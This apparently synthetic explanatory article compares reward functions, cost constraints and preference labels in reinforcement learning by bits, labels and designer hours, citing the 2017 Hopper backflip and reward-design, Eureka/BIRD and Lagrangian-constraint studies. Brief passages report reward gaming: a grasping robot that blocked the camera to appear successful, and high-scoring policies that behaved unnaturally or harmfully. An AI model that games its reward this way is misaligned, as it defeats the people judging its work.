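# Comparing reward functions, constraints and preference labels at equal information and equal human effort

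## Reward functions, constraints and preference labels as instructions of different size

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action, and the surroundings change in response. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training usually starts with a policy that acts roughly at random and, over many steps, shifts it towards actions that have led to higher scores. The scores depend on people, who have to state what the agent should do in a form that a machine can use.

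A person can tell an agent what task to do through three common channels. They can write a reward function, which is a formula or program that scores each step of the agent's behaviour. They can add a constraint, which limits how much of some measured, unwanted quantity the agent may accumulate. Or they can watch pairs of short recordings and mark the better one in each pair, and a program then works out a scoring rule from the answers.

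Reward functions, constraints and preference labels differ greatly in size. A reward function can fit into six lines, the limit in a constraint is a single number, and a set of preference labels may run to thousands of judgments. The human effort behind them also differs, and not in proportion to their length. If a researcher trains one agent with each and one behaves better, the reason may be only that its designers supplied more information or effort. To make the comparison fair, the researcher has to decide which of these to hold equal, because equalizing one does not equalize the other.

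### A formula for each channel

Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state of the surroundings and the agent's action at step $t$, and $\pi$ for the policy. A reward function $r$ gives a number to each state and action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over all the attempts the policy might produce, since both the actions and their results can be random. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so early rewards count for more. The formula is simple because all the difficulty is in writing $r$. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes writing $r$ as largely a job for experts, who commonly do it by trial and error.

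A constraint brings in a second signal. A cost function $c$ marks unwanted events at each step, separately from the reward, and a threshold $d$ caps their expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular forms, partly because the total cost has the same mathematical structure as the total reward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's capacity until it reaches a charging station. The car can use energy without penalty up to that limit, but no gain in speed makes up for exceeding it. A designer who combined speed and energy use in one reward function would have to specify how much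 speed each unit of energy is worth.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy may exceed $d$ on some attempts if it stays well below $d$ on others. Stricter variants cap the probability of exceeding the limit, or impose a limit at every step. A constraint cannot specify a task by itself, because the agent still needs a reward to maximise. In the car example, the battery determines $d$. In other cases a person has to find it, and the formula doesn't show how much work that took.

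With preference labels nobody writes $r$ at all. A program fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons, usually by means of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the total rewards that $\hat r$ assigns to two clips. The model takes the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to be

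$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The fitting program adjusts $\hat r$ to make people's answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all the labels. Training then uses the first formula, with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. The agent learns from a reward function either way, and the channels differ in whether a person or a program writes it.

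### The backflip experiment of 2017

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used preference labels to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and also wrote a reward function by hand for the same task. This is a rare case where the same people reported the human effort required for both methods on one task.

The robot, Hopper, is a standard test figure. According to the *Hopper* documentation for Gymnasium, the software library that now includes it, the robot moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, connected by three hinges. At each step, the agent observes eleven positions, angles and speeds and chooses a torque for each hinge. Hopper's built-in reward function is designed for its usual task, hopping forward, so it didn't help with backflips.

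In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe a system with three processes that ran in parallel. In the first, the agent acted in the simulation and improved its policy against the current reward model. In the second, the software showed a person pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the software discarded the pair. The third process refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. The system trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most, using disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty. The refitting also allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time, since they make mistakes even on easy pairs.

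After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do it again. The person had spent less than an hour, so each comparison took under four seconds on average. In that time, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The hand-written version appears in a footnote to the blog post that announced the work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Its writers took two hours over a reward function for the same trick. The robot learned to flip from it, but they judged the result "a lot less elegant". They printed the function in full:

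```python
def reward_fn(a, ob):
    backroll = -ob[7]
    height = ob[0]
    vel_act = a[0] * ob[8] + a[1] * ob[9] + a[2] * ob[10]
    backslide = -ob[5]
    return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)
```

Here `ob` is the list of observations and `a` is the list of torques. The entry `ob[7]` is the torso's rotation speed, and the minus sign makes backward rotation count as positive. `height` is the torso's height. `vel_act` multiplies each hinge's torque by the hinge's speed and adds up the products, so it grows with the power the joints put into the movement. `backslide` is the robot's backward speed.

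The last line multiplies the backward rotation by a factor that rises with the other three terms. Suppose the torso turns backward at 5 radians per second at its starting height of 1.25 metres, with no torque on the joints and no drift. The reward for that step is 5 × (1 + 0.375), or about 6.9. At a height of 2 metres, the same rotation earns 8. The writers multiplied by rotation, instead of using a simpler design that adds the terms, so that a robot that does not rotate earns nothing, however high it jumps. The function has no term for landing on the foot or for style.

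The six lines are not quite the whole instruction, because anyone who trains on this function must also switch off one of the simulation's default rules. That rule ends an attempt once the torso tilts out of a set range, and a backflip turns the torso all the way over. Such rules carry information about the task. The longer edition of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) explains that its experimenters removed them from their benchmark tasks so that an agent could not learn part of its goal from when an attempt stopped.

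### What the comparison left unequal

Taken at face value, the case favours labels, which took half the time and produced a better backflip. OpenAI concluded that in many cases human feedback could convey a goal faster than a hand-written function. One task with one result per channel is weak evidence for that, and the two sides differed in several other ways.

The experimenters hired contractors to label most of the benchmark tasks but labelled the backflip themselves. They knew the algorithm and had a clear idea of the flip they wanted, whereas contractors need the goal described in words. (*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), cites the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, which does not fit the paper's account.) On the benchmark tasks, contractors received a written guide, which for a four-legged robot called Ant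 gave priority to standing upright. Ant learned better from human labels than from labels produced by a program using the task's existing reward function, and the experimenters attributed this to the instruction about standing upright. Counting only labels can therefore overstate how much the labels contributed, because some of the information came from the written guidance.

Members of the team that had supplied the labels watched two animations and called one flip more elegant. No one had set a standard in advance, such as the share of flips that end upright. A reward model fitted to a team's taste has an advantage when the same team does the judging. Judging by eye can also reward the wrong thing. In the same post, OpenAI describes a robot, trained on human labels to grasp objects, that learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

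The order changed when other researchers counted the flips. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) trained one Hopper on OpenAI's hand-written reward function and another on 350 comparisons. In eight seconds, the first did two backflips and the second did one. This is weak evidence too, since 350 labels is well under half of the original 900 and the result rests on a difference of one flip. The results for a third robot are more telling. It learned from 350 human ratings of how closely its movements matched a video, and it also did two backflips, but it scored only about a sixth as much on the hand-written function as the robot trained on that function. Scoring by the function would therefore have shown a wide gap between two robots that flipped equally often. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*,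 Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in drone acrobatics, where hand-crafted rewards agreed with people's judgments 60.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The two methods may also have used very different amounts of computing. The 70 hours of simulated experience are for the robot trained on labels, and OpenAI gave no such figure for the other. A person who writes a reward function normally has to train an agent on each draft to test it, so two hours of writing could include several complete training runs. For its video-game experiments, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* put the computing cost of one run at about $25 and the labour cost of 5,000 labels, at the American minimum wage, at about $36.

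Someone also had to build the labelling system before the hour of labelling could start. OpenAI later released a version with under 1,000 lines of code, excluding the agents, according to its *Gathering human feedback*, but the number of lines is a poor measure of the labour. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, rebuilt the system from the published description as a side project. He had planned for three months but needed about eight, along with about $850 of computing, and spent most of the time finding faults. His figures overstate the extra work that labels require, because beginners take longer and some of his trouble lay in reinforcement learning itself, which a hand-written reward function also needs. Still, the time spent building the system can change which method takes less effort. If a labelling system takes 200 hours to build and then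 saves one hour per task, as the backflip figures suggest, it takes 200 tasks to recover the building time. For a single backflip, the hand-written function takes far less work.

Finally, the human effort needed to label preferences or write a reward function depends on the tools available at the time, so comparing the two channels also means comparing their tools. *PEBBLE* (2021), a later method for learning from human feedback, taught Hopper a backflip with 50 queries, an eighteenth of the original number. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 for a double backflip, which is harder because the reward model has to keep track of how many turns the robot has made. Writing a function also takes less effort than it did. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes a backflip function for Hopper that a language model generated. Its main term uses the absolute rotation speed of the foot joint, so it rewards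 turning in either direction equally. A person therefore still has to check such a function, but checking one may take far less than two hours.

### Labels, bits and hours

A comparison can equalise the number of labels, the amount of information in bits, or the hours that people spend. OpenAI's post treated the first two as the same and described 900 answers as 900 "bits" of feedback. That figure is an upper limit, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and less when the answer is easy to predict. The hand-written reward function is about 200 characters long, or about 1,600 bits when stored as plain text at eight bits per character. A compact code with short names for the sensors could reduce that to a few hundred bits.

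| Quantity | Hand-written function | Preference labels | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | about 900 | function |
| Bits | about 1,600 as plain text, a few hundred in a compact code | at most about 900 | depends on the code |
| Human time | 2 hours | under 1 hour | labels |

The same experiment therefore gives three different answers. A label budget is useful for comparing ways of learning from labels, but not for comparing these two channels, because a reward function uses no labels. Bits apply to both channels, but the ranking depends on how the reward function is written down. Time is the only one of the three that people spend in every channel and that can be measured directly. But equal hours may not cost the same, because writing reward functions requires someone who can program and knows the simulator, whereas many more people can say which of two flips looks better.

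The table has no column for a constraint because the 2017 experiment did not include one. A constrained version could keep backward rotation as the reward and cap the expected number of steps in which the torso touches the ground. This instruction would be shorter than OpenAI's function and would need no labels. Someone would have to spend time defining what counts as a touch and finding a cap that prevents crashes but still allows flips, and nobody has timed that work for the backflip.

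## Measuring the time it takes to design a reward function

People seldom get a reward function right in one draft, so they train an agent on the draft, watch what the agent does, and revise. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The time this takes is hard to measure because a computer does part of the work, and the person may be doing something else while it runs.

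### The design loop

The designer first chooses which measurable quantities to include in the reward, such as height or speed, and how much weight to give each. Training a policy on this draft then takes machine time but no human attention. Afterwards the designer watches recordings or reads scores, decides what went wrong, and changes a weight or adds a term.

Three measures describe how much work went into the result. Designer time is the number of hours a person spends writing, testing and revising, including watching the trained agent. The number of revisions is how often the person changed the draft. The number of training runs is how many agents the computer trained along the way. This can exceed the number of drafts, because training involves chance and a careful designer trains several agents on a draft before judging it. Suppose there are $n$ drafts, and that draft $i$ takes $w_i$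 hours to write, $v_i$ hours to watch and $k_i$ training runs. Then

$$\text{designer time}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i+v_i),\qquad \text{revisions}=n-1,\qquad \text{training runs}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i$$

Suppose a designer writes four drafts of a reward function and trains three agents on each. If the designer spends 20 minutes writing each draft and 10 minutes watching its agents, the work takes two hours, three revisions and 12 training runs. For its backflip reward, OpenAI reported only the time, which was two hours.

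The formula leaves out waiting, and whether waiting counts as human time depends on how long it lasts. In Booth and colleagues' experiments on a small grid, training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes. Few people can do much else in that time, so it makes sense to count it. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained simulated human arms with muscles to point at targets and press buttons. They put the training time for each change to the reward at 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. Designers can do other things during runs that long, but the wait still limits how many changes they can test. If each run takes 72 hours and runs are done one after another, a designer can complete only two in a week. With five-minute runs, a designer can test dozens of drafts in a day. Two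 people can spend the same number of hours on a reward function and make very different numbers of revisions.

Readers can rarely work out any of these figures from published work. Selder and colleagues complain that papers in their field seldom report how long the tuning took or describe the reward functions that failed.

### One reward for every environment, or one for each

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) directly timed people as they designed reward functions that had to work in several environments. A household robot, for example, must behave well in differently furnished rooms. Designers usually adjust a single reward function until the robot behaves well in every environment, which is tedious because a change that fixes its behavior in one room can spoil it in another. The researchers instead let people write a separate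 reward function for each environment and used a program to combine them.

The program treats each of these reward functions as a clue to what the person really wants. It assumes that a person usually picks weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment at hand, though not necessarily elsewhere. Let $\tilde\theta_i$ be the weights that the designer chose for environment $M_i$, and let $\xi_i$ be the path the robot takes when it follows them. For any candidate $\theta$ for the true weights, the program takes the probability of the designer's choice to be

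$$P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,M_i)\ \propto\ e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\,\theta)}$$

where $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the total reward of that path under $\theta$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Multiplying these probabilities over all the environments, and by a prior, shows how plausible each candidate is. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible candidates.

In the first experiment, 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, designed rewards for an agent crossing a grid with several kinds of terrain. They set the weights with sliders and worked on the same five grids under both methods. All of them designed the separate rewards first and the single reward second. In the second experiment, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Four sliders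 set the weights for the arm's distance from the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. A pilot had shown that people improved a lot with practice, so the experimenters varied the order of the two methods.

Averaged over both experiments, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Regret is how much worse the agent does on the true goal than the best possible agent, and the experimenters measured it in environments the designers had not seen. Because the faster method also gave the better result, comparing the methods doesn't require weighing time against quality.

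Practice cannot easily explain the result on the grid, because it favoured the single reward, which people designed second. Tiredness might have had the opposite effect. The arm experiment is better evidence on time because it had twice as many people, varied the order and found a statistically stronger time difference. The combining program does not account for all of the gain in quality either. When the experimenters applied the same kind of inference to the single reward, its regret fell but was still significantly higher than with separate rewards.

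The size of the saving is less certain. In three follow-up experiments on the grid, with 80 people each, designing rewards separately reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average. The difference in time was no longer significant with three, seven or nine environments instead of five. The two methods also performed about equally when every grid contained all five kinds of terrain, or only two. The main grid experiment had used five grids, none with every kind of terrain, and these conditions turned out to suit designing rewards separately. The method can therefore halve the designer's time when the problem splits neatly into easier ones, but it may save less in other cases.

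### What experts produced in an hour

If hours were a good measure of effort, people with similar training who spent the same time on the same task should produce reward functions of similar quality. The main study by Booth and colleagues can be used to check this. They gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour each to design a reward function. The participants had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and ranged from advanced undergraduates to one postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

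The task, called Hungry Thirsty, took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it ate at the step before. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants chose these numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings.

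Participants could have written a correct reward function almost immediately by giving a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties, and on average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. At the end of the hour, 83% had a reward function that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 47% had one that also worked when they were in opposite corners, so the other 53% had failed to specify the task.

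Most of them had ranked the four situations from worst to best and given each a reward to match. One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Although each number looks reasonable by itself, an agent that maximises the total reward does best by standing at the water and drinking for ever. It collects 0.3 at most steps there, whereas a long walk to the food risks several steps at −1.

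Further work did not reliably improve the drafts either. Booth and colleagues retrained agents, using three standard algorithms, on every draft from the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier draft clearly beat the submitted one on at least one algorithm. With one of the algorithms, a draft that one person abandoned gave an average of about 28 steps without hunger per attempt over training, while the function that person submitted gave about 0.2.

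The 15 people had chosen their final function to suit their own algorithm and settings, which the test replaced, so they didn't necessarily make their own agents worse. The threshold for "clearly" was also low, at four extra steps without hunger out of 200. The result does show that the quality of a reward function depends on the algorithm that learns from it. Booth and colleagues confirmed this by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the functions was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). A statement such as "two hours of design gave this much quality" therefore holds only for the algorithm used, and a comparison between channels has to keep the algorithm fixed or repeat the test with several.

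The amount of thinking time within the hour also differed between participants. If their runs lasted as long as those in the computing experiments, four runs would have taken between 12 and 44 minutes. Someone who chose a slow algorithm had less time left for design, but this difference would not appear in the total time.

### Counting revisions instead of minutes

Counting revisions avoids some of these problems, because the count doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs or the designer types. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) evaluates a design aid this way. The program uses the reward functions a designer has written so far to estimate what the designer might really want. It then picks a new test environment where the designer's next revision should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate, and the designer revises the reward function to handle it. Without such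 help, a designer may find the cases a reward function handles badly only by accident, perhaps after the robot is in use.

He and Dragan tested the program with fourteen robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The experts had 10 minutes to learn what the reward's features meant, and then designed rewards over four consecutive rounds. They did this with test environments from the program, with environments that a simple formula rated as difficult, and with random ones, in varying order. He and Dragan scored the resulting behaviour by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The program's environments led to the fewest violations on average.

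They describe this as a faster design process, but they measured quality at a given number of revisions. A revision prompted by a subtle near-collision may take longer than one prompted by a random scene that the car already handles, and they give no times that would show whether it does. Choosing each environment also takes about four minutes of computing, because the program tries 500 possible reward functions in 64 candidate environments, which makes 32,000 planning problems. Four minutes is short compared with a day of training, but it could well be longer than it takes to move a few sliders. Revision counts work best for comparing aids within one channel, where a revision means roughly the same thing each time. A set of preference labels has no obvious equivalent of a revision.

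### Work done before the clock starts

A designer can also save time by using someone else's work. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked them to pick the one in each pair that better matched an expert's preferences. Participants knew these preferences from the expert's ranking of 12 recorded attempts. In a session of about 90 minutes, each participant worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with an alignment score for each function, and with both the scores and a chart of where the rankings differed.

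The score measures how well a reward function's ranking of the recordings matches the expert's. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward function for a self-driving car that assigns a total of 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A way of driving that crashes one time in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked, although most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The safe trip, the risky driving, staying parked and the crash form six pairs. Five are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

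Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions, 93% when they also had the score, and 95% when they had both the score and the chart. The average time per condition fell from 661 with the reward functions alone to 334 with the score and 393 with the score and the chart. These times must be in seconds, given the length of the session. There were 11 participants, and the differences in time were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

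The experimenters did not time the ranking. They generated it from the task's true measure, which took no human effort, but on a real task an expert would have to watch 12 recordings and put them in order. Using the score saved about five and a half minutes per condition. If the ranking takes longer than that, the designer saves no time overall but still makes better choices. A team that compares many reward functions can reuse one ranking for all of them, which reduces the ranking time per function. The ranking also complicates a comparison between channels. A full ranking of 12 recordings settles 66 pairs, so a designer who uses it is relying on preference judgments as well as writing a reward function.

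Participants also differed in skill, which the averages don't show. Six of the 11 spent longer without the score and still chose worse. Three others made no mistakes without the score and were faster than when they had the score and chart. A researcher who recruited mostly people like these three would conclude that the aid wastes time.

Other timing studies also give participants part of the answer. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to find weights that reproduced it, so that people's differing ideas of success wouldn't affect the results. They list this as a limitation, since a real designer has to work out what the robot should do. They also gave participants the features. The 51.4% reduction in time therefore applies to tuning weights, which is only part of designing a reward function.

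Published advice also hides some of the work that goes into a reward function. Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies to learn which terms a reward for arm movements needs. They found that a term for closeness to the target is essential and that a bonus for completing the task ensures success. A penalty on effort is optional, and they suggest leaving it out unless the arm trembles. A designer who starts from these rules may need only a few drafts, and the measured design time will not include the more than 500 training runs behind the rules. It would be unreasonable to count all those runs toward one designer's time, but a test should give every designer the same background and report what it was.

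### When a language model writes the reward

In all of these studies a person made every revision, so the quality of a reward function was at least somewhat related to the hours spent on it. Language models that write reward code weaken that relationship. In Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward function whose policy scores best. It then gives the model a record of how the values of that function's components changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

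*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems such as Eureka. It includes an example of one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions from the same prompt. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded, though both took the same human effort. The quality of the final reward depends largely on how many drafts the system can use to train policies and how well it chooses among them.

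Earlier papers on these systems used different language models, learning algorithms and amounts of training, so a better result could have come from any of these differences. BIRD rebuilt 14 published methods in one program and compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and all methods used the same learning algorithm on a given group of tasks. Each search ran for five rounds of eight drafts, or 40 training runs, except for CARD, which trains one draft per round and used about a tenth as much simulated experience. The benchmark also separates methods that see the task's official score during the search from those that don't.

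Under these conditions the methods were hard to tell apart. REvolve, which keeps several families of reward functions instead of refining only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently ahead. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than a tenfold difference in training would suggest. The team then tested 30 design choices, such as including tips on reward writing in the prompt. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the results instead of the full record.

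A further experiment varied the number of revisions while keeping the number of training runs fixed. Eureka produced 16 drafts per task, in arrangements ranging from one batch of 16 with no revision to 16 drafts in sequence, each a revision of the last. The arrangement made no clear difference on seven of ten tasks, and the single batch did worst on the other three. Revision helps on some tasks, but counting revisions would have ranked the full sequence, with 15, above the single batch, with none, on all ten tasks, while counting training runs would have ranked the two as equal.

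The roughly 1,500 searches for the main results used about 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 1.5 million each. The 93 searches on humanoid robots took about 2,200 hours on graphics processors, or about 24 hours each. These figures leave out the human work of writing each task's official score or reward, which five of the six methods received during the search. The sixth, RDA, has a vision-language model look at still images from each attempt and rate how far the robot completed the task. On a new task without an official score, a user would need either a model like this or a person to watch and rate the attempts.

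The BIRD team also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two team members rated recordings for whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally, without knowing which method had produced each recording. On two humanoid robot tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function that comes with the task. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, which earned comparable rewards.

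There were only two raters, both from the team itself, and 70 of their 73 ratings on these two tasks were at the bottom of the naturalness scale. With so few raters and so little variation in the ratings, the result is not evidence that high-scoring policies move worse than low-scoring ones. It does show that a policy can earn a high reference reward while behaving in a way the designer would reject, and the two hand-written movements show this without relying on much human judgment. In a different group of tasks, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

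Having a vision-language model watch the recordings instead of a person does not remove the problem. The model's ratings differed most from the official score on the best policies, where distinguishing good from very good matters most in a search, though this result is tentative because there were few recordings. The model also rated recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the team found this only because people checked. They also found errors in the task descriptions.

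Automation leaves a person with two jobs, describing the task and checking the finished behaviour, and the BIRD team did not time either. A comparison that counts only the minutes spent typing a prompt would make automatic reward writing seem to take almost no human time. A researcher comparing it with preference labels would have to time both jobs, report the training runs and tokens separately, and say whether the search had access to a score that someone had already written.

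## Counting the work behind a cost threshold

A comparison that counts only a constraint's threshold leaves out the other work needed to specify the constraint. The threshold is the most visible part, and because it is a single number, a constraint seems to take less human effort than a reward function or a set of labels. Suppose a game designer wants a character to stand in lava at most 1% of the time. The 1% has no effect until someone writes a cost function that detects lava, which requires simulator data about what the character is standing on. The character also needs a main reward, and the designer has to know or find out whether 1% is achievable.

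*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) compared constraints with hand-set penalties on a task of this kind. The task resembles controlling a computer-run character in a video game.

### Searching for penalty weights

The agent moves around a simulated arena and has to reach a green tile. It earns 1 for reaching the tile and a small reward for getting closer. It must also look at a visible marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The usual way to add such requirements is to subtract penalties from the reward:

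$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-w_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}]-w_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}]-w_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{no energy}]$$

Each symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 on steps where the event happens and 0 on all others. The designer chooses the weights. If they are too low, the agent ignores the requirements, and if they are too high, it neglects the tile.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Each added requirement therefore multiplied the number of combinations by seven. They trained one agent on each combination for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 attempts. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents looked at the marker often enough, and many also navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 agents met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did.

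### Thresholds stated as rates

The constrained version keeps the event detectors and drops the weights. For each event $k$, the cost function $c_k$ equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The average of such a function over $N$ steps is the share of steps on which the event happens, so the threshold $\tilde d_k$ is a rate:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_k(s_i,a_i)\le\tilde d_k$$

For lava, $\tilde d_k$ is 0.01. Many constrained methods instead limit a discounted total, which is harder to choose by intuition. The arena's discount factor is 0.9, so successive steps have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to about 10 over a long attempt. A rate of 1% therefore corresponds to a total of about 0.1. Roy and colleagues divide the total by the sum of these weights to turn it back into a probability, which a designer can understand.

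### How a Lagrange multiplier finds the weight

The computer still has to work out how heavily to weigh lava against progress towards the tile. It does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. For a single constraint, the method combines both goals in one formula,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total or rate of the cost, $d$ is the threshold and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to lower it, in a loop:

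1. The agent trains for a while on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, which has the same form as a hand-set penalty.
2. The program measures how often the event happened in recent steps.
3. It updates the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. The agent goes on training with the new weight.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 2, and the agent spends 6% of its time in lava against a limit of 1%. The multiplier rises by 2 × 0.05 to 0.6, so the penalty for time in lava grows. If the agent later spends 0.5% of its time there, the multiplier falls by 2 × 0.005 to 0.59. It falls slowly because the agent can be far above the 1% limit but at most one percentage point below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

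In the arena, the program updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps, or 5,000 times in a run of 10 million steps. Through these updates, the computer does in a single run the search that a designer would otherwise do by trial and error over many runs.

The search can fail if the agent takes a long time to satisfy a constraint, because the multiplier keeps growing. Roy and colleagues showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, an impossible constraint, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier became so large that learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always add up to 1.

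### What happened with five constraints

Roy and colleagues then tested five constraints: the three from the grid search, a speed limit, and a rule that the agent may be off the ground at most 40% of the time. They trained five agents in each experiment. Agents trained with one constraint at a time learned the task within 3 million steps and satisfied the constraint.

With all five constraints at once, the agents met the limits but failed to learn the main task, even after 10 million steps. The rescaled multipliers left almost no weight on the main reward while the agents were searching for a way to satisfy all five. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth constraint, requiring the agent to reach the tile in at least 99% of attempts. The agents then met every limit and reached the tile. They learned even faster when the multiplier for success could also raise the weight on the main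 reward, because that reward is given for each bit of progress. The same method worked with four behavioural constraints on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

Roy and colleagues describe their approach as needing "minimal to no tuning", but the sixth constraint fits that description poorly. The first specification produced an agent that obeyed the limits and ignored the task, so the designers added this constraint, as they would have added a term to a reward function. Anyone using the method now can include the success constraint from the start, but a full count of the original work would include the revision.

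### Whether the grid search was a fair opponent

The two approaches used the same hand-written detectors, so better detectors cannot explain the difference in results. It also means that constraints saved none of the work of writing detectors, which may be the larger part of the job. Both approaches needed the percentages too, since Roy and colleagues used them to decide which agents on the grid had passed. The experiments differed in other ways:

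| | Fixed penalties, largest grid | Constraints, final arena experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements besides the main reward | 3 | 5, plus the success constraint |
| Numbers chosen by hand | 7 candidate values for each weight | 6 thresholds |
| Agents trained | 343 | 5 |
| Steps per agent | 3 million | 10 million |
| Total steps | 1,029 million | 50 million |
| Agents that met the requirements and did the task | none | met on average over the five agents |

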